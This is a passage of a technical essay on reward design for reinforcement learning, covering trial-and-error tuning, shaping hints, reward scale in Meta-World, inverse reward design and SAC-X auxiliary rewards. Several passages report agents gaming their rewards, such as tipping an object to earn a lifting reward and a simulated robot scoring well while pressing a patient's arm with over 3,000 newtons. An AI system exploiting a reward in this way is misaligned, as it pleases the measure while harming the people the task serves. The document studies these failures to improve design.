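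Knox and colleagues found no obvious loopholes in the driving rewards, and suspect that trial and error had removed them. A designer who sees a car driving in circles, or an arm flipping a brick, will fix the reward before publishing it. Faults that don't show in the trained agent's behaviour are more likely to remain. For nine of the rewards, the researchers could calculate the total for a car that stays parked and for one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven gave the car that crashes a higher total than the parked car.

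Another drawback of trial and error is that it tunes the reward to the conditions of the trials. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), measured this effect in a small grid world. An agent scores a point for each step it isn't hungry. Food is in one corner and water in another, the agent becomes thirsty at random, and it can't eat while thirsty. The designer sets the agent's reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

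Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the actual task. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the order had stayed the same. In a similar comparison of four learning algorithms, with 107 rewards that people had written, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One of those rewards led to a score of about 232,000 with one standard algorithm and 107 with another. A reward tuned for one algorithm may thus need retuning for another, even on the same task.

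The researchers also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, work on this task for an hour. All the available algorithms could learn it from the sparse reward, but 97% of the participants added hints. The intended policy was optimal under 25 of the 30 final rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The participants knew that their reward had to work for every layout, but many wrote one that worked only when food and water were closer together.

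Most of these mistakes had the same cause as the arm's failure to let go of the brick. Of the participants, 83% chose rewards by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being both. The best policy for that reward was to stay by the water and drink forever. Booth and colleagues tested only one grid world, so their percentages may not carry over to robot arms, where a designer has many more terms to get wrong but may also spend weeks on the reward instead of an hour.

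A more recent experiment shows that tuning a reward for a single task can take dozens of adjustments, even with help. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. The participants saw pairs of recorded landings, were told which one an expert thought was better, and could check the total reward their weights gave each landing. Five had no further help. They changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in only 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert overall. They changed the weights 44 times on average, and their agents succeeded in 63% of attempts. With groups this small, the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

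### Trial and error by language model

Since about 2023, researchers have handed much of this work to language models. The model writes a reward as code, a program trains an agent on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated tasks that include robot manipulation. In one example, a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and the agents trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. A plausible reward can evidently still fail, so the program has to train agents to find out which rewards work.

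The gains also shrank in later rounds. Most of the generated rewards were weighted sums, and the later revisions mainly adjusted the weights, much as the researchers working on driving had done by hand. The study then tested 30 refinements of the procedure, such as giving the model a summary of earlier results, but only four clearly helped across tasks. Automation saves the designer work on each trial, but these methods still run a new search for every task, with many training runs in each.

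A high score at the end of the search doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour either. Two of the study's authors watched recordings of the trained agents and rated how natural they looked. Nine of the 67 policies for simulated humanoid robots had earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters are too few to measure how common unnatural behaviour is. But the force on the arm doesn't depend on their opinion, and it would be hard to notice in a video, which some of these methods use to check whether a reward has worked.

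## Why a new task calls for new tuning

Riedmiller and colleagues predicted that a shaped reward would need retuning for the banana-shaped object. They gave little support for this, remarking only that some shapes limit the possible grasps or are harder to balance.

To test directly whether a new task needs new tuning, a designer could tune a shaped reward until the arm stacked cubes reliably, then train one new arm on the banana with the same reward and another with a retuned version. Anca and colleagues came close when they switched from cubes to Tetris-like pieces, but they enlarged the network and changed the reward at the same time, so it isn't clear which change helped.

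There is still a reasonable argument for the claim. It has four premises:

1. Shaping terms describe one way of doing the task with one kind of object.
2. The right size for a hint depends on how long and how difficult the rest of the task is.
3. Learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of the rewards.
4. A designer often discovers a bad setting only after training a robot on it.

If all four hold, a reward that worked for one object can fail for a new one, and fixing it takes repeated training runs. All four are at least partly true, but each has exceptions, some of which weaken the argument considerably.

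### Terms that fit one object

Suppose the designer of the cube task wants to reward lifting. The cube's centre is 2.5 centimetres above the table when it lies flat. Even if the arm balances the cube on a corner, the centre rises only to about 4.3 centimetres. The designer can therefore reward the arm whenever the centre is above 5.5 centimetres, because the cube must then have left the table.

The banana's centre also starts at 2.5 centimetres, but the arm can raise it to about 6 centimetres by tipping the banana onto one end. The arm would then earn the lifting reward without lifting the banana, much like the arm that flipped a Lego brick in the experiments of Popov and colleagues. The designer made no mistake in the original task, because the height of a cube's centre was a reliable sign of lifting, but it stopped being one when the object changed.

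The history of Meta-World, a widely used benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, shows the same problem on a larger scale. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, describe how its developers wrote the original rewards. They began with a task in which the arm picks up an object and carries it past a wall. The reward led the arm through a fixed sequence:

- move above the object and open the gripper,
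- move down,
- close the gripper,
- rise high enough to clear any wall,
- move above the goal,
- move down again.

For the other tasks, the developers removed the steps that didn't apply. This worked fairly well for some tasks, but for others, no amount of training on the adapted reward would have led to a high success rate. After users reported problems, the developers rewrote many of the rewards, as Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues (2021) note in *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*. The new version replaced the single adapted sequence with 50 mostly separate reward functions.

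A defender of shaping could reply that the original sequence was a poor template. The developers tried to make the new rewards less prescriptive, so that the arm would not make movements that served the reward but not the task, such as rising to avoid an obstacle. They built each reward from conditions that each give a value between 0 and 1. Once the arm satisfies a condition, that condition's value stays at 1 and no longer influences what the arm does.

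The auxiliary rewards in SAC-X also suggest that much of the geometry problem is avoidable. The test for whether one object is above another compares the lowest point of the first with the highest point of the second, which works for both cubes and bananas. A shaping term for lifting could likewise reward the arm when the object's lowest point is 3 centimetres above the table, so that tipping the banana on end would earn nothing.

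However, careful measurement can't supply a reward term that the new task needs and the old one didn't. A cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so a reward for stacking cubes can ignore which way the cube faces. The banana's orientation may determine whether the grasp holds and whether the banana balances.

### How large a hint can be

A hint size that works for one object can also fail for another. The following model illustrates this but does not describe any of the experiments.

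An arm is holding an object above the place where it belongs. A hint pays $g$ per step for as long as the arm holds on. If the arm lets go, it earns nothing for $k$ steps, while the hand withdraws and the object settles. After that, it earns 1 per step if the object stays in place, which happens with probability $p$, and 0 per step if the object has fallen. Holding on forever is worth

$$g + \gamma g + \gamma^2 g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-\gamma},$$

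and letting go is worth $p\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. Letting go is therefore better only if

$$p\,\gamma^k > g.$$

The table gives the success rate the arm needs with γ = 0.99. At 50 milliseconds per step, ten steps last half a second.

| Steps without reward after letting go | Hint of 0.25 per step | Hint of 0.5 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 55% |
| 50 | 41% | 83% |
| 100 | 68% | Not even 100% is enough |

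Suppose the designer has settled on a hint of 0.25 and a delay of ten steps, and halfway through training the arm succeeds in 40% of its attempts with the cube. Letting go is worth more than holding on, so the learning algorithm makes the arm let go more often, and the arm improves with practice. With the banana, the arm succeeds in only 20% of its attempts at the same stage. Holding on is then worth more, so the arm lets go less and less often, and its success rate has little chance to improve. The designer would have to reduce the hint to below 0.18 to make letting go worth more.

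In this example, stacking the banana is still the best behaviour, since an arm that succeeded 90% of the time would earn far more by letting go than by holding on. The arm gets stuck during learning, and demonstrations or episodes that begin with the banana almost in place can help it without changing the reward. But with a hint of 0.5 and a delay of 100 steps, even an arm that never fails should hold on. The hint has changed which behaviour is best, so better exploration would only help the arm learn to hold on sooner. A designer has to change the reward in the second case but not necessarily in the first, so a harder object doesn't always require retuning.

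The model is also harsh, because an arm that drops the object never gets another chance. Suppose instead that it can have the object back in its hand $m$ steps after a failure. Letting go is then better if

$$p\,\gamma^k + (1-p)\,\gamma^{k+m} g > g.$$

With a hint of 0.25, a delay of ten steps and another 20 steps to pick the object up again, the arm needs a success rate of only about 9% instead of 28%. This may be one reason the arm in the Lego experiments learned to stack despite its reward for holding the brick. The object's shape also affects this threshold. A cube that falls off the block usually stays within reach, but a banana may roll off the table, which would return the threshold to 28%.

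A cautious designer could choose a very small hint from the start. A hint of 0.05 would lower the threshold to about 6% even if dropped objects were lost, but errors in the value estimates would more easily obscure it, and a penalty for movement could outweigh it. Potential-based shaping would entirely remove the incentive to hold on, but the designer would still have to find a potential that helps with the new object.

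The designer could also leave the hint at 0.25 and raise the reward for a finished stack from 1 to 10 per step. The threshold would fall to about 3%. But the value of a finished stack would rise from 100 to 1,000, and not every learning algorithm works well after such a change.

### Reward scale

Multiplying every reward by ten can change how well an algorithm learns, even though in theory it leaves the best policy unchanged. Most algorithms train the value network on its squared error, which becomes a hundred times larger if the rewards and estimates grow tenfold. In Soft Actor-Critic, the bonus for random behaviour also counts for only a tenth as much relative to the reward. When the Meta-World developers wrote their new rewards, they found that PPO worked significantly better with a maximum reward of 10 per step than with a maximum of 1.

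The difference between the two versions of Meta-World was much larger. In the task of picking up an object and placing it at a goal, the original reward ranged from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step, while the new reward ranged from 0 to 10. The developers also gave all 50 new rewards roughly the same range, whereas the totals under the original rewards varied more from task to task. This matters when one network learns many tasks, because the tasks with the largest rewards tend to produce the largest errors and can dominate training.

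McLean and colleagues trained several multi-task methods on both versions, with ten runs per condition. Three of the methods, Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE, differ in how their networks share parameters between tasks. These were their average success rates:

| Method | 10 tasks, original rewards | 10 tasks, new rewards | 50 tasks, original rewards | 50 tasks, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
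| Soft Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% | 18.6% | 58.4% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% | 61.2% | 65.3% |

(For MOORE on 50 tasks with the new rewards, McLean and colleagues also give a figure of 72.0%, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.)

Changing the reward almost tripled PaCo's success rate on ten tasks and affected which method looked best. An earlier publication had reported success rates of 88.7% for MOORE and 71.8% for Soft Modularization on ten tasks, but MOORE's figure came from the new rewards and Soft Modularization's from the original ones. When McLean and colleagues trained both methods on the new rewards, Soft Modularization did slightly better.

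They attribute much of the difference to scale, and found that the value network's error was far lower with the new rewards. But the new rewards also describe the tasks differently, and some of the original ones could never have led to high success, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale alone. To find out, one could keep the original rewards and rescale them to give every task the same range.

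Some algorithms are also much less sensitive. McLean and colleagues tested two meta-learning methods, which train an agent to adapt quickly to tasks it hasn't seen. One, MAML, did about equally well with either version of the rewards. In their implementation, it predicts returns with a simple linear model refitted to each new batch of experience, which keeps the learning signal small whatever the size of the rewards. The other, RL², did much worse with the original rewards, probably because its network receives the raw rewards as an input. Engineers can therefore reduce the problem by changing the algorithm instead of the reward.

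Scale is also a weaker reason for retuning when a banana replaces the cube, because the swap doesn't make any of the rewards larger or smaller. Scale becomes a problem only if the designer changes the weights for another reason, for example by raising the reward for stacking so that the arm will let go.

### Separate weights for each task in a recent system

Researchers still design rewards with separate weights for each task. Narendra, Maribjonov and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two simulated arms on five tasks, such as picking up a cube from behind a wall and opening a cabinet. The reward for task $i$ has this general form:

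$$r^{(i)} = \alpha^{(i)}\,[\text{success}] + c\,\big(\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)\big) + \beta^{(i)} \cdot [\text{events}] - [\text{penalties}]$$

The success weight $\alpha^{(i)}$, the intermediate-event weights $\beta^{(i)}$ and the function Φ that measures progress can differ from task to task. The progress weight $c$ and the weights on the penalties for movement, collisions and time have no task index.

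Narendra and colleagues call the progress term potential-based shaping, but their formula multiplies the plain difference in Φ by a weight and omits the discount factor that the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell requires. Narendra and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 in their tasks, so the theorem doesn't quite apply. The events and penalties need not have the required form either, so the weights can affect which behaviour is best as well as how quickly the arm learns.

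The researchers also rescale the total reward in each task so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 1,000. They explain that a return of 50 might be excellent in one task and poor in another. Comparing tasks on the original rewards would therefore be misleading.

A formula with separate weights suggests that the designers didn't expect one set to suit every task, but it doesn't show that a shared set would have failed. Narendra and colleagues don't report the values they chose or compare them with others. At least one training method, OmniReset (discussed later), is a counterexample because it uses the same reward for several manipulation tasks.

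### Finding a bad setting

The Meta-World developers tuned their new rewards by training agents on them. They wanted PPO to learn each task within 20 million steps, and when an agent failed, they could add conditions to that task's reward until training worked. PPO eventually reached a success rate of about 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

Each such trial takes hours. A training run by McLean and colleagues lasted about 6 hours for ten tasks and 25 hours for all 50, on one high-end graphics processor. Narendra and colleagues needed about 19 hours for 400 million steps with their full system. Their reward has seven adjustable weights, even counting all the event weights for a task as one. Testing every combination of a high and a low value for each would take 128 runs, or more than three months on one machine. A designer would test far fewer combinations, but can't tune each weight separately,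 because the right hint for holding an object depends on the reward for stacking it, as the letting-go threshold shows.

A designer can find some bad settings before training. If the designer can estimate the delay after letting go, they can use the inequality above to check whether even a perfect arm would earn more by holding on. Knox and colleagues used a similar calculation to compare the rewards for a parked car and a car that crashes. Such checks can detect a shifted optimum, which depends only on the reward and the task. They are much less useful for predicting a trap, because that depends on how often a half-trained robot succeeds, which the designer usually doesn't know before training.

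Faster simulation also makes trial and error quicker. Narendra and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of their environment at once on a single workstation. A designer can't speed up trials on a real robot this way.

Like shaping, SAC-X requires trial and error, because designers have to train an agent to find out whether the auxiliary rewards they chose help. SAC-X has an advantage only if the same auxiliary rewards work for many tasks, so that designers rarely have to choose new ones. In the banana experiment, for example, the arm learned to stack the banana using the auxiliary rewards from the cube task.

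### Evidence about what the designer wants

More generally, rewards need retuning because designers check them only in the situations they have in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that a robot should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the setting the designer wrote the reward for.

"Inverse Reward Design" uses a robot that crosses a grid to reach a target as its main example. The designer expects dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the reward has no penalty for it. If the robot encounters lava and follows the reward literally, it may drive straight through.

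To avoid this, the robot has to work out which other rewards the designer might have meant. The reward for a route $\xi$ is $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ describes the route, for example by the number of steps on each type of ground, and $w$ contains the weights. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights that the designer wrote and $w^*$ the weights that would express what she really wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde{M}$:

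$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\big]\Big)$$

The average is over the routes a robot following $\tilde{w}$ would take in the training environment. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives the probability of each possible $w^*$ given $\tilde{w}$.

If the training environment has no lava, the robot behaves the same there whatever the weight on lava. The robot therefore can't infer from a missing penalty whether the designer minds lava. It considers a sample of the rewards the designer could have meant and plans for the worst of them. In tests where lava covered 5% of the grid, such robots drove into it much less often than robots that took the reward literally.

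In another version of the test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. In the new environment, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that relied only on the first sensor would drive onto the lava. The cautious robot could tell that a reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so it went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

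The banana task contains both problems. A cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so a reward tuned on cubes gives no evidence of how the designer wants the arm to turn the banana, just as the first robot's reward gave no evidence about lava. When a cube is lying on the table or in the hand, the height of its centre always matches whether it is off the table, like the readings of the two sensors, but this is not always true of the banana. The old reward may still have been perfectly good for its original task.

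Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on small grids with simple rewards and simulated designers, so it isn't a ready solution for robot arms. A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that would be useful. An arm that avoided every unfamiliar grasp, for example, might never learn to pick up a banana. The researchers suggest that a robot could instead ask the designer when it is uncertain.

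Some of the same researchers later used this idea to make reward design easier. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) observe that a reward that has to work in several environments often needs many rounds of tuning. In their method, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and a program infers a common reward from them. This was faster and easier than writing a single reward for all the environments, and the results were better. The method worked best when the separate problems were simpler than the combined one. The designer still has to write a reward for each new environment, but no longer has to find one set of weights that fits them all.

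A sparse reward also depends on the setting it was written for, although it usually has less that can go wrong. The SAC-X reward for stacking depends only on what the red cube is touching, which is a good test when there are just two objects on the table. If the scene also had an open box and the program counted it as an object, the arm could earn the same reward by dropping the cube into the box.

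## How an agent learns from many sparse auxiliary rewards

A sparse reward leaves a designer less to retune, but an arm that never stacks a cube by chance can't learn to stack from it. SAC-X produces the first stacks by having the arm practise easier skills. The arm spends half of each episode on one skill and half on another, and occasionally the cube ends up on the block. The stacking policy then learns from the whole episode, regardless of which policies controlled the arm.

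### The thirteen auxiliary rewards

For the simulated stacking task, Riedmiller and colleagues used 13 auxiliary rewards besides the external one:

- two for touch, one for pressing on something with the fingers and one for touching nothing,
- two for movement, one for the red cube and one for the green block,
- nine for where the cube is relative to the block: close to it, above, below, left or right of it, and each of these four directions combined with "close".

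Most of these rewards are simple tests that give 1 or 0. For "close", the test uses the distance $d$ between the centres of the two objects:

$$r_{\text{close}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d \le 10 \text{ cm} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For "above", it compares the lowest point of the cube with the highest point of the block:

$$r_{\text{above}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \min_z(\text{cube}) \ge \max_z(\text{block}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

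The "above" test ignores the cube's horizontal position, so the arm can earn the reward anywhere over the table by lifting the cube higher than the top of the block. The list has no separate reward for lifting, so "above" serves as one. The reward for "above and close" is the product of the "above" and "close" rewards.

The rewards for moving an object depend on its speed $v$:

$$r_{\text{move}} = \begin{cases} |v| & \text{if } |v| \ge 3 \text{ mm/s} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

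The touch reward also varies, rising with the force on the fingers until it reaches 1 at one newton. In their plain-language account, Riedmiller and colleagues describe every auxiliary reward as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which simplifies the touch and movement rewards. They also mention rewards for extreme joint angles and for forces at the wrist, but the list for the stacking task includes neither.

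Some of the 13 rewards require no skill, because the hand starts out touching nothing and the cube may already be to the left of the block. Others, such as the reward for moving the cube, require contact with the objects. *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* (2020), which builds on SAC-X, argues that the exact choice of auxiliary tasks can vary, as long as together they lead the robot to collect rich enough data for the main task.

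### One episode

The arm has 14 intentions, one for each auxiliary reward and one for stacking. A scheduler picks one at the start of the episode and again halfway through, after 180 steps (9 seconds). (A footnote in the paper gives 150 steps, but the simulations used 180.) The arm needs to follow an intention for this long to achieve anything. If the scheduler switched at every step, the movements would largely cancel out, as random commands do.

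Suppose the arm has learned to push the cube around but has never lifted it. The scheduler first picks the intention for moving the cube, so the hand goes to the cube and pushes it across the table. When the 180 steps are over, the hand is still next to the cube. The scheduler then happens to pick the intention for "above", which has never earned its reward, so its movements are close to random. But random movements are much more likely to lift a cube that is already between the fingers than one on the other side of the table. Riedmiller and colleagues use the same example to explain why practising one skill helps the arm discover another.

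At every step, the program computes all 14 rewards, whichever intention is in control. The table shows six of them at five moments of such an episode, with speed in metres per second. In this episode, the cube slips out of the arm's fingers and, by chance, lands on the block.

| Moment | Touch | Move cube | Close | Above | Above and close | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hand approaches the cube | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
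| The fingers push the cube at 10 cm per second | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The cube slides to within 10 cm of the block | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The fingers hold the cube still, just above the block | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The cube rests on the block, clear of the hand | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The replay buffer stores each step with its state, its action and the full list of rewards, so the agent can use the same episode to learn pushing, lifting and stacking. The "above" intention learns from the first half of the episode as well as the second. Being next to the cube led to a lift, so the estimated value of being there rises. After enough such episodes, the intention will go to the cube by itself. The scheduler can then use it in the first half of an episode, as a starting point for a harder task.

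A rough calculation shows how much time this can save. Suppose that in each episode, random movement has a 1 in 50 chance of bringing the hand to the cube. From there, it has a 1 in 50 chance of lifting the cube, and then a 1 in 50 chance of dropping it onto the block. An agent with only the stacking reward gets no reward until all three happen in the same episode, which takes about 125,000 episodes on average.

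With auxiliary rewards, the arm can learn each stage before it attempts the next. It first reaches the cube after about 50 episodes, then learns to do so reliably. If the scheduler picks at random, one episode in 14 then starts with that skill, and one in 50 of these leads to a lift, so the first lift takes about another 700 episodes. The first stack takes about 700 more, for a total of roughly 1,450. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the time the arm needs to master each skill after its first success. But the waiting times add up instead of multiplying, provided each stage has its own reward.

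### Learning from another policy's steps

One neural network estimates the action values $Q(s,a)$ for each reward, and another contains the policies. In both networks, all the intentions share the lower layers, and each intention has its own upper layers, called a *head*. Each policy head gives the mean and spread of the velocity command for each of the nine joints.

In the example, the "above" intention was in control when the cube landed on the block. To learn from this, the stacking intention needs an estimate of the reward its own policy would have collected from the same states. The simplest method adds the stacking reward for the recorded step to the discounted value of continuing from the next state with the stacking policy. This is valid whichever policy chose the recorded action. But each update propagates the stacking reward back by only one step, and the movements that led to the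 stack may have begun a hundred steps earlier.

Looking many steps ahead would be faster, but those steps reflect what a different policy did. Riedmiller and colleagues use an existing method called Retrace, which looks ahead along the recorded steps but gives them less weight if the stacking policy would have been unlikely to take the same actions. Each step multiplies the weight by

$$c_k = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_{\text{stack}}(a_k \mid s_k)}{b(a_k \mid s_k)}\right)$$

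where $b$ is the policy that was in control. (The program stores $b$'s probability density for each action in the replay buffer for this purpose.)

Suppose the stacking policy was half as likely as the policy in control to take one action, twice as likely to take the next and 0.8 times as likely to take the one after. Each factor is limited to 1, so the factors are 0.5, 1 and 0.8, and whatever comes after these three steps is weighted by their product, 0.4. Without the limit, twenty actions in a row that were each twice as likely would multiply the weight by more than a million, and a few such episodes would dominate the learning.

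If the two policies are similar enough that each factor is 0.95, a reward ten steps later keeps 60% of its weight, not counting the usual discount, and a reward a hundred steps later keeps about 0.6%. The effect of a stacking reward therefore spreads back quickly through steps where the two policies behave alike, but needs repeated updates to get past steps where they don't.

The algorithm then adjusts each policy to make actions with a high estimated value more likely. It also rewards each policy for staying somewhat random, so that the arm keeps trying variations.

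In the simulations, 36 arms collected experience in parallel, and 36 learning programs drew episodes from the replay buffers and computed updates. A central server averaged the updates and sent the new networks back. On the real robot, a single arm collected the experience for ten learning programs.

### Why intentions train on each other's states

Riedmiller and colleagues combine the training of all the intentions into one objective. In simplified notation, it is

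$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_j,\ a\sim \pi_i(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\,Q_i(s,a)\,\big]$$

where θ stands for the parameters of the policy network, $i$ is the intention in training, and $p_j$ is the distribution of states that the arm visits when intention $j$ is in control. In words, every intention should choose good actions for its own reward, starting from any state in which any of the intentions might leave the arm.

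Ordinary multi-task training would include only the terms where $i = j$, so each policy would learn to act in the states it reaches by itself. With 14 intentions, there are 14 such terms, and the SAC-X objective adds the other 182.

These extra terms matter because the scheduler changes intentions mid-episode. The stacking intention may take over when the cube is in the hand, at the edge of the table or already on the block. Early in training, it would never pick up the cube itself, so if it learned only from states it reached itself, it wouldn't learn how to act after another intention had picked the cube up. Riedmiller and colleagues call intentions "compatible" if each can do its task from whatever state the previous one leaves.

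Popov and colleagues used a trained controller to start episodes closer to the goal. In SAC-X, the other intentions bring the agent closer to the goal instead, and none of them has to be able to stack.

The objective weights the states from every intention equally, but the algorithm only approximates this because it samples from the replay buffer, where most of the states come from the intentions that the scheduler picks most often. The size of the rewards can also matter, as it did in Meta-World, because training each intention adjusts the layers they all share. A reward of 1 per step generally leads to larger adjustments to those layers than a reward of 0.1 for a slowly moving cube.

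### Choosing at random

The simpler of the two schedulers, SAC-U, picks each intention with equal probability. It picks twice per episode from 14 intentions, so there are 14 × 14 = 196 possible sequences. A particular sequence, such as moving the cube and then trying to lift it, comes up about once in 196 episodes, or roughly once every five or six rounds with 36 simulated arms.

Many other combinations are useful too, because several intentions leave the hand near the cube. As the intentions improve, random choices also produce harder starting positions. Riedmiller and colleagues therefore argue that a random scheduler is less naive than it seems.

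The disadvantage of SAC-U is that it keeps practising skills that no longer help. The stacking intention controls the arm for only one fourteenth of the time, even when the arm has mastered everything else and only needs to place the cube more precisely.

### Choosing by results

The other scheduler, SAC-Q, learns which intentions lead to external reward. It estimates the external return over the whole episode for each possible first choice, and over the second half for each pair of choices. Each estimate is an average over the last 50 trajectories. Older results would be misleading because the intentions keep changing, and one that never led to a stack earlier in training may now do so regularly.

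SAC-Q then picks intention $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\hat R_i/\eta)}{\sum_j \exp(\hat R_j/\eta)}$$

where $\hat R_i$ is the estimated external return after choosing intention $i$. This is a *Boltzmann distribution*. The number η, called the *temperature*, determines how strongly the scheduler prefers the intentions with the best results.

Suppose there are only three intentions, with average returns of 0, 2 and 6. At a temperature of 2, the three exponentials are $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.7$ and $e^3 \approx 20.1$. Dividing each by their sum, about 23.8, gives the probabilities in the middle row of this table:

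| Temperature | Return 0 | Return 2 | Return 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | less than 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

At a high temperature, SAC-Q behaves almost like SAC-U. As the temperature approaches zero, SAC-Q always picks the intention with the highest return. The SAC-X paper says that this happens as the temperature goes to infinity, but that contradicts the paper's own formula and is presumably a misprint.

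At a temperature of 2, the average return in the example is about 5.3, compared with 6 if the scheduler always picked the best intention. Trying the other intentions therefore lowers the average return by about 0.7. This is worthwhile early in training, when the estimates are poor and an intention that looks useless may soon improve.

The right temperature depends on the size of the external reward. If a designer multiplied the reward by ten, the returns would be 0, 20 and 60, and at a temperature of 2 the scheduler would almost always pick the third intention. In the simulations, the external rewards are all 1 or 0 per step, which makes it easier to keep the same temperature across tasks.

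Before the arm has stacked anything, every average is zero and SAC-Q picks at random, like SAC-U. If one of the 50 trajectories behind an average then has a return of 100, the average rises to 2. At a temperature of 2, this makes the choice about 2.7 times as likely as one that has never led to a stack. If the stack was luck, the preference disappears once that trajectory is no longer among the last 50. Otherwise, the scheduler repeats the choice and collects more stacks, and the stacking intention learns from them. Eventually that intention stacks by itself, and the scheduler picks it most of the time.

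Vezzani, Neunert and colleagues (*What, not how*, 2020) saw this shift when they used SAC-Q to train a real arm to put a peg into a hole. Each episode had up to three intentions. At first, the scheduler chose among them almost at random. After about 15,000 episodes, when the arm had learned the task well, the scheduler chose the insertion intention most often.

SAC-Q chooses each intention based on which intentions came earlier in the episode, but not on the state of the arm or the objects. After the intention for moving the cube, its next choice doesn't depend on whether the hand is next to the cube or has knocked it out of reach. The table of averages also grows quickly with the number of choices per episode. With 14 intentions, there are 196 sequences of two choices, 2,744 of three and 38,416 of four, too many to estimate from recent episodes.

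The scheduler also credits an intention only for external reward in the same episode. Its formula measures return on the main task, although Riedmiller and colleagues describe its aim in plain language as maximising progress on that task. An intention that teaches the arm a useful skill gets no credit unless it leads to a stack in that episode. The arm keeps practising such skills only because the temperature leaves some probability of choosing them.

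The scheduler treats the intentions as fixed while it learns. Riedmiller and colleagues did this to preserve the individual intentions. If external return could also change the intention for moving the cube, that intention might become a second stacking policy, and the arm would lose a skill it still needed for exploration. For problems with several external tasks, such as stacking the two blocks in either order, they trained a separate scheduler for each task and picked one of the schedulers at random.

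### What the forerunners did with auxiliary rewards

Three systems had already trained many policies on many rewards at once before SAC-X did in 2018. SAC-X differs from them mainly in which policies control the robot during training.

| System | In control during training | How the auxiliary rewards help a main policy |
|---|---|---|
| Horde | A policy set by the experimenters, often random | There is no main policy |
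| UNREAL | The main policy | Through shared features |
| Intentional Unintentional Agent | The policy for one hard task | Through shared features |
| SAC-X | The main and auxiliary policies in turn | Through shared features and the experience they collect |

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011), the oldest of these systems, showed that a robot can learn several skills from experience it gathered while following a behaviour other than any of those skills. *Horde* splits the learning among many independent sub-agents, called *demons*. Each demon learns to answer one question about the robot's future. Some make predictions, such as how long the robot will take to stop, and others learn a policy that maximises a reward of their own.

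In one experiment, a small wheeled robot turned left, turned right or stopped at random for 100,000 steps, or almost three hours. From this experience, eight demons each learned to maximise the reading of a different sensor, such as a proximity sensor or the magnetometer. A single demon took about 25,000 steps to learn a similar policy when it controlled the robot itself, so training all eight one after another would have taken about twice as long. In another experiment, the robot wandered at random for eight and a half hours. A demon trained on the recording could turn the robot around and drive it straight to a lamp.

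Random movement was enough in these experiments because a robot that spins at random soon faces in every direction. But an arm that moves at random hardly ever picks up a cube, so thousands of demons could learn from its data without getting a single example of lifting. Sutton and colleagues tested what the demons had learned by letting them control the robot afterwards, but didn't use them to collect better experience. They largely left open how a robot should use such knowledge.

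UNREAL, the agent for games and mazes, never lets its auxiliary policies act, though Jaderberg and colleagues mention using them directly as an interesting direction for future research. That would require a different algorithm, because UNREAL's main policy learns which actions to choose only from its own recent experience. If a pixel policy took control and found a reward, the main policy couldn't learn from those steps, whereas SAC-X's stacking intention can learn from steps taken by other intentions.

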